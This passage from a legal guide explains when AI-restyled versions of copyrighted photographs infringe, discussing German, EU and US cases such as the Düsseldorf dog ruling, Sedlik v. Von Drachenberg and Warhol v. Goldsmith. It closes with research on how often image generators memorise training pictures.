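The provider's terms and the user's settings determine how long the provider keeps an upload and whether it may use the picture for training. Deleting the output may not delete the upload or a stored face profile. Ren and colleagues recommend that systems with reusable profiles require the subject's consent and include a way to delete the profiles. An artist who doesn't want a provider to hold the photograph can run an open model such as Stable Diffusion on their own computer and keep control of the working copies.

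## How much of a copyrighted photograph may an output copy before it infringes?

Whether an output infringes depends on which parts of the photograph it copies. Neither American nor German law sets a share that an artist may safely copy. An output that keeps a portrait's pose, framing and light may infringe even if it shows a different face, but keeping only the subject does not infringe, even if the subject is easy to recognise.

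This question comes before fair use because an artist needs no defence for an output that copies no protected expression. But uploading the photograph copies the whole picture, and that copy may infringe even when the output does not.

### The underwater dog

The Düsseldorf case about the underwater dog allows a direct comparison between a source photograph and an output made from it. The photographer sells portraits of dogs diving for toys. A former business partner, who runs a dog school, uploaded one of her portraits to an AI tool, used image-to-image generation to make a comic-style version, and put it on his website. Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo* reports that she sent him a cease-and-desist letter without success. She then applied for a preliminary injunction, a court order that can stop publication before a full trial.

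The Regional Court of Düsseldorf refused, and on 2 April 2026 the Higher Regional Court upheld the refusal for different reasons (case I-20 W 2/26).

The appeal court began with what the photographer had contributed. She had framed the dog tightly, and her choice of angle and focus made its body almost disappear, so that viewers saw little more than the head and the toy. The court regarded this interplay of sharpness and movement as her artistic achievement. It then looked for her choices in the AI image. The main points of comparison, as Fstoppers, heise online's *AI images in copyright law* and D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* describe them, were these:

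| Element | Photograph | AI image |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Tight, with little visible except the head and toy | The whole dog |
| Perspective | An angle that almost hides the body | A different perspective |
| Sharpness | Shallow depth of field, with the body blurred | A flat cartoon style |
| Movement | A dynamic effect from exposure and aperture | No such effect |
| Anatomy | The dog as the camera recorded it | Exaggerated paws |
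| Subject | A dog reaching for a red toy underwater | The same |

The AI image matched the photograph only in its subject, which the court treated as an idea anyone may use. In the court's view, the photographer had come across the scene, not created it. Viewers could recognise the same dog in the same setting, but the court did not accept this as proof that the AI image had copied her work.

This element-by-element method was new in Germany, where courts used to ask whether two works made the same overall impression. In 2024, for instance, the Regional Court of Düsseldorf awarded damages to an artist whose works another man had copied and sold. The court's press release, *Schadensersatz für nachgeahmte Kunst* (Landgericht Düsseldorf, 2024), gives the matching overall impression as a reason.

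The appeal court moved away from that test because of *Mio/konektra*, the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 4 December 2025 in two furniture disputes. National courts must now "seek out and identify the creative choices" in a work (quoted in *Skating between human magic and machine*). Infringement then depends on whether those choices are recognisable in the later work. In *Can AI-generated content infringe pre-existing copyright works* (2026), DLA Piper applies the same reasoning to AI outputs and doubts that an output reproduces a work nobody can recognise in it.

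The new test helped the dog school's operator, but it will not always help the person who copies. A comic or an oil painting usually makes a different overall impression from a photograph, but that difference may no longer be much protection if the photographer's framing and light are still recognisable.

On 20 February 2026, Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2026), held that a claimant must specify which protected elements the other side took and where they appear. Judges do not have to search a large set of photographs for the ones that support the claim.

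### Why the "free adaptation" defence failed

German law lets an artist publish a new work based on someone else's if the new work keeps a sufficient distance from the original. The lower court had decided the dog case on this ground, treating the comic as a free adaptation. The appeal court disagreed because a free adaptation must itself be a copyrighted work.

The operator had to prove that his image qualified as a work. The court had told him to explain his prompts and creative decisions, but he did not, and the court found that the image was not a work. He still won because the comic had not reproduced the photographer's protected choices. He therefore did not need a defence, much as an American artist in that position would not need fair use.

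A user whose output does keep the photographer's framing and light would need the defence that failed for this operator, and would have to show real creative control over the result. Saved prompts and intermediate versions would be the obvious evidence.

### How far the Düsseldorf ruling reaches

The IT lawyer Jens Ferner, quoted by Heise online, calls the decision the most precise by a German higher court on photographs used as input for generative AI. But it came from a preliminary proceeding, not a full trial. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for such cases, has not ruled on the point, and Shkurka describes the decision as persuasive, not binding.

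The Düsseldorf ruling may also be a poor guide to posed pictures. *Copyright liability for AI-outputs* (Duhanic, 2026) summarises the court's distinction as one between the motif and the photographer's "creative technical execution". That distinction works well when the photographer finds the motif, as with the dog underwater. In a posed portrait, the photographer creates part of what looks like the motif, so a court that followed Düsseldorf closely could still find that an output which copied the pose had taken protected expression.

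### The upload as a separate copy

Some of the anger at the Düsseldorf ruling is about uploading the photograph more than about the comic. Digital Camera World's *German court rules against photographer whose 'original' image was used* accepts that illustrators often work from reference pictures they don't own, but objects that the dog school's operator did something different when he fed "the actual photograph" into a machine.

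Uploading a photograph is legally different from looking at it in a magazine and drawing from it, because the upload copies the whole photograph, while the person drawing copies only what ends up in the drawing.

The Düsseldorf court does not appear to have decided whether that copy was lawful. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright* (2026), the photographer asked the court to prohibit reproduction of the AI image, and neither Morgan Lewis nor heise online reports any ruling on the upload. The case is therefore weak support for anyone who wants to upload a stranger's photograph.

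A German case about training data comes closer to the issue. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that publishes datasets of links to pictures with descriptions. *KI und Urheberrecht*, a press release from Hamburg's appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, explains that LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to compare the image with its description. In December 2025 the court held that the download was a reproduction, permitted only by an exception in the German Copyright Act.

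The main exception was for text and data mining, which CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* describes as automated analysis that extracts information, such as patterns and correlations. An artist who uploads a portrait to get a stained-glass version wants a picture, not information, so the exception probably would not help. Kneschke has appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The ruling may not mention users' uploads, but it could change what counts as data mining.

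American law reaches a similar starting point more directly. A copy can infringe even if nobody else sees it, so an artist who uploads a copyrighted photograph without permission must rely on fair use for the upload, whatever the output contains. If the artist runs an open model at home, the provider makes no copy, but the artist still does.

A photographer is unlikely to hear of an upload unless the output looks familiar. In an American lawsuit over the output, the claimant has to prove both that the artist copied from the photograph and that the two pictures are substantially similar. The upload record would prove the copying, and the artist could hardly argue that the resemblance was a coincidence, but the record would not show that the output took too much.

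A contract can fill some of this gap. Shkurka recommends that photographers deal with AI reuse in their contracts and licences. The dog school's operator had worked with the photographer, and if he had promised not to put her files into an AI tool, she might have had a claim whatever the comic looked like.

### The Miles Davis tattoo

The best-known recent American case on this question doesn't involve AI. In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis. Years later the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, used the portrait as a reference for a photorealistic tattoo on a friend's arm and posted pictures of her work on social media. Like an artist with an image generator, she turned a portrait into a picture in another medium. Sedlik saw the posts, and the IPKat's *Ninth Circuit dispensing with intrinsic copyright infringement test* (2026) reports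 that he tried to discuss the matter with her before he sued in a federal court in California.

The jury found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to Sedlik's photograph. According to Naraghi in *When Substantial Similarity Becomes Subjective*, the jury did find substantial similarity in the "process images", posts that showed the tattoo in progress, because they reproduced the photograph, but it found them to be fair use.

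So the finished tattoo needed no fair use defence, but some pictures of the work in progress did. Similarly, uploading a photograph to an AI tool could need a defence even if the output does not. The comparison is limited because Von Drachenberg published her process images, while an artist's upload normally stays private. A jury's verdict on fair use also does not bind any other court.

### The two tests behind the verdict

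The verdict on the tattoo depended on rules that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has used for nearly half a century. A copyright owner has to satisfy two tests:

- **The extrinsic test** is objective. It asks whether the later work shares protected elements of the original. A judge may decide it, and experts may give evidence.
- **The intrinsic test** is subjective. It asks whether an ordinary reasonable observer would find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel". At trial, the jury decides this.

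A photographer can therefore prove that an artist copied the lighting and angle of a portrait and still lose because the jurors feel the new picture is different. A tattoo may feel different from a photograph for reasons unrelated to how much the tattooist copied.

On 2 January 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the verdict. According to the staff summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, the panel considered whether the evidence allowed only the opposite conclusion and held that Sedlik had not shown this. The panel did not itself compare the tattoo with the photograph. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Inks Affirmance for Kat Von D* calls the decision "largely procedural". Even before later events overtook it, the decision did not give general permission to copy portraits.

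Two judges, Kim McLane Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, wrote separately to criticise the intrinsic test. One complaint was that it makes results hard to predict. Another, as Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) explains, was that it treats the two sides unequally. A defendant who loses at trial can often ask the appeal court to reconsider the extrinsic test, but a photographer who loses on the jury's overall impression has almost nothing to appeal, because appeal judges rarely overrule that impression.

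According to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict*, Johnstone also objected that the test had drifted from its statutory foundations and left juries without guidance.

One reason to ask ordinary viewers is that they may notice at once when a photographer's choices combine to make a distinctive picture, even if each choice looks minor in an expert's list. The objective test can also take account of such combinations. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* discusses *Yonay v. Paramount*, a Ninth Circuit case about the film *Top Gun: Maverick*, in which a copyright owner could rely either on protected elements or on an original selection and arrangement of elements. In a portrait, that arrangement could be the combination of a pose with particular lighting and cropping.

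### The rehearing

On 9 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the January decision and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, a step that Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight* describes as rare. At the argument on 29 September, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to end the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The IP Policy Institute's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) lists a brief by copyright scholars supporting the tattoo artist. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

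If the judges drop the intrinsic test, an artist in California could no longer count on a jury to find that a restyled picture feels different. A photographer who lost at trial would also have more to argue on appeal. Hughes Hubbard & Reed note that the change could bring the Ninth Circuit closer to other federal appeals courts. Sedlik might still have to persuade a second jury, under the new rule, that the tattoo infringes.

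### The Hachette book covers

A freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette Book Group, alleging that it had used AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown's romance and thriller novels from his copyrighted art. On 8 July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

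He had to show that the covers were similar to his art, even though he alleged that AI had made them from it. This fits the rule that a derivative work must incorporate some of the original. An artist who discovers that a company fed their picture into a generator still has to show that the output is similar to the picture, at least if the claim is about the output.

The case is weaker evidence about photographs because the claimant's work was artwork. A painter invents the figures in a scene, so a painting usually contains more protected expression than a photograph of the same scene. The dismissal also may not be final, since the headline includes the words "for now".

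### What each court compared

All three courts required more than proof that one picture was based on another. They differed in how they assessed similarity and in whether judges or jurors assessed it. The judges in Düsseldorf listed the photographer's choices and checked the AI image for them. The California jurors also had to consider the overall feel of the tattoo. In New York, a judge found the claimed similarity insufficient and ended the case without a trial, at least for now.

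California's current rule is probably more forgiving than Germany's to an artist who copies a photograph closely but changes the style. In California, the photographer must prove similarity in both the elements and the feel, and a new medium can change the feel without changing the elements. European law stopped relying on overall impression in December 2025, and Sedlik has asked the Ninth Circuit to make a similar change. If the court does, the two approaches will be much closer.

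### Example B at low and high strength

Suppose the photographer of the musician in example B lit the face from one side, cropped the picture tightly and posed the musician with one hand against the cheek. An artist uploads the portrait and asks for a stained-glass window.

At a strength of 0.3, the output will probably keep the pose, the crop, the pattern of light and much of the face. A court that followed the Düsseldorf method would disregard the face and look for the other three. It would probably find infringement if the dark and bright panes of glass matched the photographer's shadows. The artist's best argument would be that the glass had flattened the light and focus until only the pose remained.

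A Californian court would start with much the same list, and the photographer would have a good chance of passing the extrinsic test. The jury would then decide whether the window had the same concept and feel as the portrait. The artist might win at this stage, because the Miles Davis verdict shows that a jury can find no such similarity even in a photorealistic copy in another medium. If the jury did find it, the artist would have to rely on fair use, where *Warhol v. Goldsmith* is the main obstacle.

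At 0.8, the window may show a different person in a looser version of the pose. If the photograph and the output share only a musician with a raised hand, the photographer probably loses under either approach. A US judge might well decide the case on the extrinsic test, without sending it to a jury.

An artist is most likely to misjudge the risk in the middle of the range. At 0.6 the output often looks like a picture of someone else but keeps the pose, the framing and the broad pattern of light, and the photographer may have rights in those elements. Losing the likeness may help against a complaint from the musician but does little against the photographer's claim.

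If a court can settle the question by comparing the two pictures, it won't ask what the strength setting was. Small features can survive even when the subject has changed, so it makes sense to check the output against the photograph for the same light, crop, angle and hand placement. Output from an editor with no strength setting needs the same check. If asked only to turn a portrait into stained glass, such an editor will probably keep most of the composition, which makes the result closer to the 0.3 case than to the 0.8 one.

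An artist can reduce the risk by asking for a new pose, angle and lighting, or by describing the musician in words instead of uploading the photograph. Uploading copies the whole photograph at every strength setting, and only the text description avoids that copy.

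## When is using a copyrighted source photograph fair?

If an output takes protected expression from a copyrighted photograph, fair use depends mainly on what the artist then does with the output. The artist will probably lose if they sell it for a purpose the photograph already serves, such as illustrating an article about the sitter, but has a much better chance if they publish it to mock the photograph. Changing the style, for instance from a photograph to stained glass, is rarely enough by itself to make the use fair.

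The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol used silkscreens to reproduce the face from someone else's portrait photograph in a new style, and the result was much like that of image-to-image generation.

### The Prince portraits

In 1981 Newsweek hired Lynn Goldsmith, a photographer of rock musicians, to photograph Prince, who was becoming famous. The magazine ran one of her concert pictures. She kept the others, including a black-and-white studio portrait. In 1984 her agency licensed that portrait to Vanity Fair for $400, for use in one issue as an "artist reference for an illustration". Vanity Fair hired Warhol to make the illustration. He had the photograph cropped and its contrast raised, then printed it by silkscreen and added colour by hand. The magazine published a purple version and credited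 Goldsmith for the source photograph.

Warhol made 15 other pictures from the photograph without Goldsmith's knowledge. When Prince died in 2016, Vanity Fair's parent company, Condé Nast, paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to use an orange one on the cover of a tribute magazine. The Foundation had taken over the series after Warhol's death. Goldsmith received neither money nor credit, although People magazine paid her $1,000 that year to use one of her photographs in its own tribute. She told the Foundation that it had infringed her copyright, and the Foundation sued her for a ruling that it had not.

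The trial judge sided with the Foundation, partly because Warhol had turned a vulnerable-looking person into a larger-than-life icon. An appeals court reversed and found that all four factors favoured Goldsmith. The Foundation took only the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, to the Supreme Court, where it lost seven to two in May 2023.

### Why a new style was not enough

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion focused on the 2016 magazine cover. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits of Prince, and magazines used both to illustrate stories about Prince. The Foundation had also licensed its picture for money. The majority concluded that these two facts together counted against fair use unless the Foundation had another good reason for copying.

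The Foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The majority was willing to assume that he had, but held that new meaning does not settle the first factor. It based this on the copyright owner's right to prepare derivative works. A film of a novel adds new expression and may change the story's meaning, yet the studio still needs a licence. If new meaning were enough for fair use, novelists and photographers would lose most of that right. A transformative use, one with a new purpose or character, must therefore differ from the original more than a derivative work does.

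The U.S. Supreme Court describes two ways to justify copying. In the broad sense, a use is justified if its purpose is distinct from the original's. In the narrower sense, it is justified if the new purpose reasonably requires copying that particular work, as a parody does. Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans were justified in both senses. The label existed to sell soup, while the paintings commented on consumerism and needed the familiar label to do so. The Andy Warhol Foundation never claimed that the Prince pictures commented on Goldsmith's photograph, which was unpublished when Warhol worked from it.

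The majority worried that a looser rule would let anyone make small changes to a photograph, sell the result to accompany a story about the sitter, and claim a transformative use. Image generators make that worry more pressing because Warhol's process took skilled labour, while a user can now restyle a portrait with a one-line instruction and produce versions in twenty styles within minutes.

Stating a serious intention does not help much. Courts look at what the artist does with the picture and what viewers can reasonably perceive in it, so a saved prompt that asks for "a critique of fame" proves little.

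AI colourisation changes a photograph even less than Warhol did. The trust that controls Ansel Adams's publishing rights has publicly opposed AI-colourised versions of his photograph "Moonrise, Hernandez, New Mexico", as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *VARA Lawsuit Filed Against FIFA After Artist’s Mural Painted Over* reports. The trust complains that colour distorts Adams's vision, but a fair use court would ask what the coloured version is for. If someone sells it as a landscape print, it serves the same purpose as Adams's own.

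### The dissent, and what the Court left undecided

In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, argued that the majority had treated Warhol like an Instagram filter. She said a magazine editor choosing between the photograph and the silkscreen would not consider them interchangeable, because they look different and convey different things. The majority answered that buyers often prefer an adaptation to the original, and that this preference can't be enough, because then every derivative work would qualify.

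Kagan's more practical objection was that artists can't always buy a licence. The owner of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" refused one to the rap group 2 Live Crew, whose version reached the public only because the group could rely on fair use. The majority replied that artists have other protections, since copyright doesn't cover ideas or facts and eventually expires. Those protections are some help to an artist who needs only the idea of a portrait, but not to one who needs the photograph itself and can't afford a licence or get an answer from its owner.

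The ruling is narrower than the dissent suggests. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Goldsmith was challenging only the 2016 licence and similar future licences. The majority expressed no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully create, display or sell the original pictures. It added that its analysis might differ if the orange portrait had appeared in an art magazine beside an article about Warhol. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, thought that showing the picture in a nonprofit museum, or in a commercial book about 20th-century art, might well be fair.

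The same picture can be fair use in one setting and infringing in another, so an artist who has a good defence for a museum show may not have one for magazine licences or merchandise.

### Did Goldsmith's reference licence matter?

*What the Warhol Court Got Wrong* (Silbey and Subotnik, 2024) argues that the Court misunderstood what Vanity Fair had bought in 1984, confusing permission to use a photograph as a reference with permission to make a derivative work. Painters have worked from reference photographs almost since photography began. Some of their pictures stay close to the photograph, and others take a fact from it, such as the shape of a nose. Silbey and Subotnik argue that nobody can tell whether a new picture is a derivative work without looking at it, and that the majority avoided looking because it did not want to judge art.

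They also point out that people sometimes ask for permission they don't legally need, so paying a fee doesn't prove that the law required one. The photographers they interviewed did not think every picture made from a reference needed a license. For these photographers, it depended on what the new picture looked like and what it was for.

Photographers can reply that they already sell licences for reference use. Goldsmith offered evidence, which the Foundation did not contradict, that photographers generally license others to make stylised versions of their work. The majority observed that photographers like her make their living from such licences. Warhol paid for some of the photographs he used. If artists could restyle portraits without paying, photographers' income from licensing would shrink.

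Each side is right about a different stage of the case. A licensing custom can't turn an unprotected idea into protected expression, so Silbey and Subotnik have the better argument about whether a picture infringes. But the Foundation no longer disputed substantial similarity by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. Once an output copies protected expression, the lost fee is evidence of market harm. It shouldn't be conclusive, because a copyright holder could claim a lost fee for almost any use.

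The argument for reference use is also weaker for uploads, which copy the whole photograph.

### Cariou, Kienitz and Graham

Before 2023, the most generous ruling for artists who use photographs was *Cariou v. Prince* (2013). Patrick Cariou had published a book of portraits of Rastafarians in Jamaica. The painter Richard Prince enlarged and collaged pictures from it, painted over some of the faces, and sold the results through a New York gallery. The federal appeals court in New York held that 25 of his 30 works were fair use because they had a different character from Cariou's calm portraits. Prince had testified that he wasn't trying to comment on the photographs, but the court held that fair use doesn't require a new work to comment on the original. It sent the other five works back to the trial court, and the parties settled.

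An artist can no longer rely on *Cariou* to argue that a new look is enough to make a use fair. Some of its results may still be right, since Prince changed certain photographs heavily and sold the works as expensive paintings to collectors who were not looking to buy Cariou's pictures. But a court would now also ask why he needed those particular photographs.

*Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation* (2014) offers firmer support. Michael Kienitz had photographed Paul Soglin, the mayor of Madison, Wisconsin, who wanted to end the city's Mifflin Street block party even though he had attended the first one as a student. A small company downloaded the portrait from the city's website, reduced it to a few flat tones, coloured the face lime green and printed it on T-shirts with the words "Sorry for Partying". It sold 54 shirts.

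The federal appeals court in Chicago found fair use but criticised *Cariou* for relying so heavily on transformation. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern about derivative works nine years later. The Chicago court gave most weight to the amount taken and the effect on the market. The company had removed the background, the colours and nearly all the effect of the lighting, leaving little beyond a hint of a smile and the outline of a face. Kienitz had no plans to license the picture for clothing and did not argue that the shirts had reduced demand for it. The court still had some sympathy for him because the company was mocking the mayor, not the photograph, and could have used any picture of Soglin. It said that fair use does not exist to protect lazy appropriators.

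An artist can follow the method in *Kienitz* by using an output that doesn't keep the photographer's lighting, tones and background. Such an output might not be substantially similar to the photograph in the first place.

Richard Prince was less successful in *Graham v. Prince*. In 2014 he exhibited large prints of Instagram posts, one of which included Donald Graham's photograph of a Rastafarian man smoking. Prince kept nearly all of the photograph and added comments beneath it. A week before the Supreme Court ruled for Goldsmith, a trial judge in New York refused to accept Prince's fair use defence without a trial. The case ended in January 2024 with a judgment for Graham. A new frame and a caption add less to a photograph than most AI restyling does, but *Graham* shows that an artist's standing in the art world does not excuse the copying.

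### What counts as a justification

Two appeals courts have since explained which reasons for copying are good enough. In *Romanova v. Amilus Inc* (2025), the Second Circuit, which had also decided *Cariou*, considered a photograph of a woman with two snakes. Jana Romanova had licensed it to National Geographic for a single use. A subscription website then republished it without permission in an article about the growing number of pet photographs online. The website's owner never appeared in court, but the trial judge raised fair use on its behalf and dismissed the claim because the article conveyed a different message from the photograph.

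The appeals court reversed. Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had introduced the idea of transformative use, wrote that the new message has to come from the copying itself. The website's message that pet photographs were increasing came from the text next to Romanova's picture, not from copying the picture. An artist who posts a restyled portrait above a paragraph about fame has the same problem, because the message about fame comes from the paragraph.

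Leval also held that every fair use claim needs a justification, not only parody. Criticism of the original is the best-known kind, but the Second Circuit listed others that courts had accepted:

- Search engines may copy pictures as small thumbnails that lead users to the originals.
- A newspaper in Puerto Rico could print a beauty queen's photograph because the photograph had cost her the title, and readers wanted to judge it for themselves.
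- A book about President Kennedy's assassination could print charcoal sketches of frames from Abraham Zapruder's film, because the public had an interest in the evidence and the sketches did the film's owner little harm.

The Zapruder sketches are the closest of these to an AI-restyled photograph, because someone copied photographic frames in charcoal. The change of medium did not make the use fair, and a similar sketch sold as decoration would not have had the same justification.

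The Tenth Circuit's *Whyte Monkee Productions, LLC v. Netflix, Inc.* (2026) is more encouraging for people who copy. Netflix's series *Tiger King*, about the zoo owner Joe Exotic, used 66 seconds of a 24-minute video of Exotic's husband's funeral, which Timothy Sepi had recorded with a camera on a tripod. The series cut between Exotic's eulogy and his mother-in-law, who said that he was acting. In 2024 the same judges ruled against Netflix on this video because the series commented on Exotic and not on Sepi's work. They withdrew that decision, reheard the case, and found fair use on 30 April 2026.

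The judges reasoned that a sufficiently different purpose justifies a use in the broad sense, so the use does not also have to target the original. Sepi's video commemorated the dead man, while the series used it to illustrate Exotic's showmanship. The other three factors also favoured Netflix. Ball and Cox-Parra note in *Tenth Circuit Roars* that the video was largely factual and already public, the series used only a small part, and Sepi showed no harm to his market.

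These decisions conflict less than they seem to. Under either one, an artist who uses a portrait as a portrait needs a specific reason for using that particular photograph. The *Tiger King* ruling helps an artist most when the new purpose is plainly different, for example when a restyled news photograph appears in a work about how newspapers covered an event. The ruling also depended on the clip being short, at about 0.35% of the series, whereas a restyled photograph is often the whole of the new work.

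### The Oasis painting

A pending case could test whether selling original artworks based on a photograph is fair use, a question the Supreme Court left open. On 20 August 2026 the Welsh photographer Justin Thomas sued the painter Elizabeth Peyton, the gallery David Zwirner and the auction house Sotheby's in New York. According to Hyperallergic's *Artist Elizabeth Peyton Sued Over Painting of Oasis Brothers*, he alleges that her 1996 painting of Liam and Noel Gallagher is a "slavish copy" of his 1995 photograph of the two embracing.

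Peyton's painting resembles an enlarged part of the photograph, with details of her own such as a blue flowered sleeve. Thomas's lawyer says she changed only the medium, cropping, colours and brushwork. Many AI-restyled portraits change their source photographs about as much. Peyton can argue that a unique painting for collectors serves a different market from a press photograph. Thomas can answer that both show the same embrace to people who want to look at the Gallaghers, and that his photograph appears on the cover of a book he published in 2024.

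### Example B as a print, a cover and a parody

Suppose the artist in example B has made the stained-glass version of the musician's portrait at low strength, so that the output keeps the photographer's pose, crop and side lighting. The four factors would probably favour these parties:

| Factor | Gallery print | Cover of a magazine about the musician | Parody of the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
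| Purpose of the use | Uncertain | Photographer | Artist |
| Nature of the photograph | Photographer | Photographer | Photographer, with little weight |
| Amount used | Photographer | Photographer | Artist, if no more than the joke needs |
| Effect on the market | Depends on the photographer's sales | Photographer | Artist |

**The magazine cover** closely resembles *Warhol v. Goldsmith*. The photographer made the portrait for a magazine, and the artist has sold another magazine a picture of the same person for the same purpose. The photograph is creative, since the photographer posed and lit the sitter, and the output copies most of what makes it distinctive. Under the fourth factor, courts consider what would happen if everyone did the same. If magazines could turn any portrait into a stained-glass image for free, they would have less reason to pay photographers. The artist's fair use argument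 is stronger if the cover story is about AI art and discusses this picture, because the magazine is then using the output as the subject of the article.

**The gallery print** is the hardest of the three to predict. The artist can argue that the Court left open whether such sales are fair, and that a decorative window serves a different purpose from an editorial portrait. The photographer can argue that both are portraits for people who admire the musician. If the photographer sells prints, or licenses artists to make them, the market factor becomes a serious problem for the artist. A single work is also easier to defend than an edition of 500, which looks more like a poster business. A free exhibition in a nonprofit museum would be safer still, but not automatically fair use.

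**The parody** has the strongest case for fair use, provided that it mocks the photograph. The artist might keep the brooding pose and dramatic shadows but show the musician asleep against the raised hand, to make fun of solemn celebrity portraits like this one. In 1998 the federal appeals court in New York considered a film advertisement that put Leslie Nielsen's face on a pregnant body, in imitation of Annie Leibovitz's famous photograph of Demi Moore. The court found that the advertisement was a parody and fair use, even though it was commercial and closely copied the photograph's pose and lighting.

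A picture that ridicules only the musician is satire, and the artist then has to explain why they needed this photograph. A parody also works only if viewers recognise the photograph it imitates. Leibovitz's photograph was famous, but few people may remember a magazine portrait from 1985. Publishing the two pictures side by side could help viewers see the joke, but it would copy the whole photograph again.

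The photographer's probable refusal to license the parody would matter little. Silbey and Subotnik found that photographers tend to object to critical uses, which is one reason the law doesn't make criticism depend on their permission. The law does not treat it as market harm if the parody makes people think less of the photograph, but it would if buyers chose the parody as a substitute portrait of the musician.

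### The upload

Uploading the photograph makes a separate copy, which needs its own defence. If the published output is fair, the artist can argue that uploading the photograph was a necessary step towards it. Several of the uses the Second Circuit listed in *Romanova* involved copying whole works into a system that never showed the public the full copy. Those examples help an artist whose upload stays private. But if the output is an infringing magazine cover, the upload's purpose is no better than the cover's.

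The law is less clear when the output copies nothing protected from the photograph, as may happen at a strength of 0.8. The artist can argue that the upload did no harm because nobody would buy such a window instead of the photograph. The photographer can point to the $400 that Vanity Fair paid Goldsmith for reference use and ask for a similar fee. *Warhol v. Goldsmith* does not resolve this, because Vanity Fair had a licence when it gave Warhol the photograph. Developers make an argument related to the artist's about the copies they use for training, but they copy for a different purpose.

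### Narrower exceptions abroad

Most countries have no general fair use defence. They list specific exceptions, such as quotation, news reporting or parody, and an artist has to fit one of them. In the European Union, the relevant exception covers caricature, parody and pastiche, and is wider than American law in one respect. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deckmyn* (2014) that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and express humour or mockery, but doesn't have to be about that work. A German artist could therefore use the portrait to mock the musician, which in the United States would be satire and need a further justification.

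The pastiche exception matters more for a serious restyling like the stained-glass window. In a dispute over a two-second sample from the band Kraftwerk, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what "pastiche" means. In June 2025 the EU court's Advocate General advised that a pastiche openly imitates the style of an existing work while differing noticeably from it, and that the exception does not permit artistic reuse in general. The window is a doubtful case on that view, because it keeps the photographer's composition and replaces the style. The opinion does not bind national courts, so an artist who plans to publish in Europe should check the EU court's judgment.

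## Does it matter what photographs the generator was trained on?

The training images matter a great deal to the developer and much less to an artist who uses the generator. Using a public domain source photograph doesn't make the developer's earlier copying lawful, but if that copying was unlawful, the developer is normally responsible. The artist's main risk is that the output reproduces a copyrighted training image. This is rare and mostly happens with pictures that appear many times on the internet.

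Suppose an artist uploads "Migrant Mother" (example A) to a generator whose developer later loses a lawsuit over training. That ruling does not make the artist's picture an infringing copy. A photographer who objects to the picture still has to show that it took protected expression from one of their photographs, and the Hachette book cover case failed because the plaintiff did not show this. But the artist could lose access to the generator. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and a developer that owes large damages may withdraw a model or charge more for it.

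### How often generators reproduce training images

A generator has memorised a training image if it can produce a near copy of it. The best-known measurement is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues. They tested an early version of Stable Diffusion in four steps:

1. They picked the 350,000 pictures with the most duplicates in a training set of about 160 million.
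2. They used each picture's caption as the written instruction and generated 500 images from it, or 175 million in all.
3. They looked for captions that kept producing almost the same image from different random noise, a sign that the model was recalling a picture.
4. They compared those images with the training images.

Researchers who tried to extract training pictures from a generator found 94 near copies, and a check by eye raised the total to 109, or about 3 for every 10,000 pictures tested. Of the copies, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. The attack worked most often on pictures with at least 100 duplicates in the training data.

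An ordinary user faces a lower risk than that, because the researchers searched where memorisation was most likely. But their definition of memorisation required a match to nearly the whole picture, so it would miss an output that borrowed only a photograph's pose and lighting, which can be enough to infringe.

Newer kinds of model can memorise training images too. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, studied models that generate a picture by predicting each part from the earlier ones. They recovered 698 training images from one such model, which was trained on about 1.3 million. To do this, they supplied the start of each picture's encoded form and had the model complete the rest, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a typed request would reproduce a training image.

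The number of training images also matters. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained small diffusion models on face photographs for *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025). The models needed about the same amount of training to make convincing new faces regardless of the size of the set, but memorisation began later when the set was larger. A developer with a very large collection can therefore stop training before much memorisation occurs. Someone who fine-tunes a model on twenty portraits by one photographer can do far less training before memorisation begins, so an artist has more reason to be wary of a downloaded add-on that imitates a named photographer than of the general model it modifies.

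Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate pictures before training. Some researchers have also tried to switch off the parts of a trained network that seem to hold a memorised picture. This is less reliable, because *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to the encoded instruction could bring such pictures back.

### When a memorised photograph becomes the user's problem

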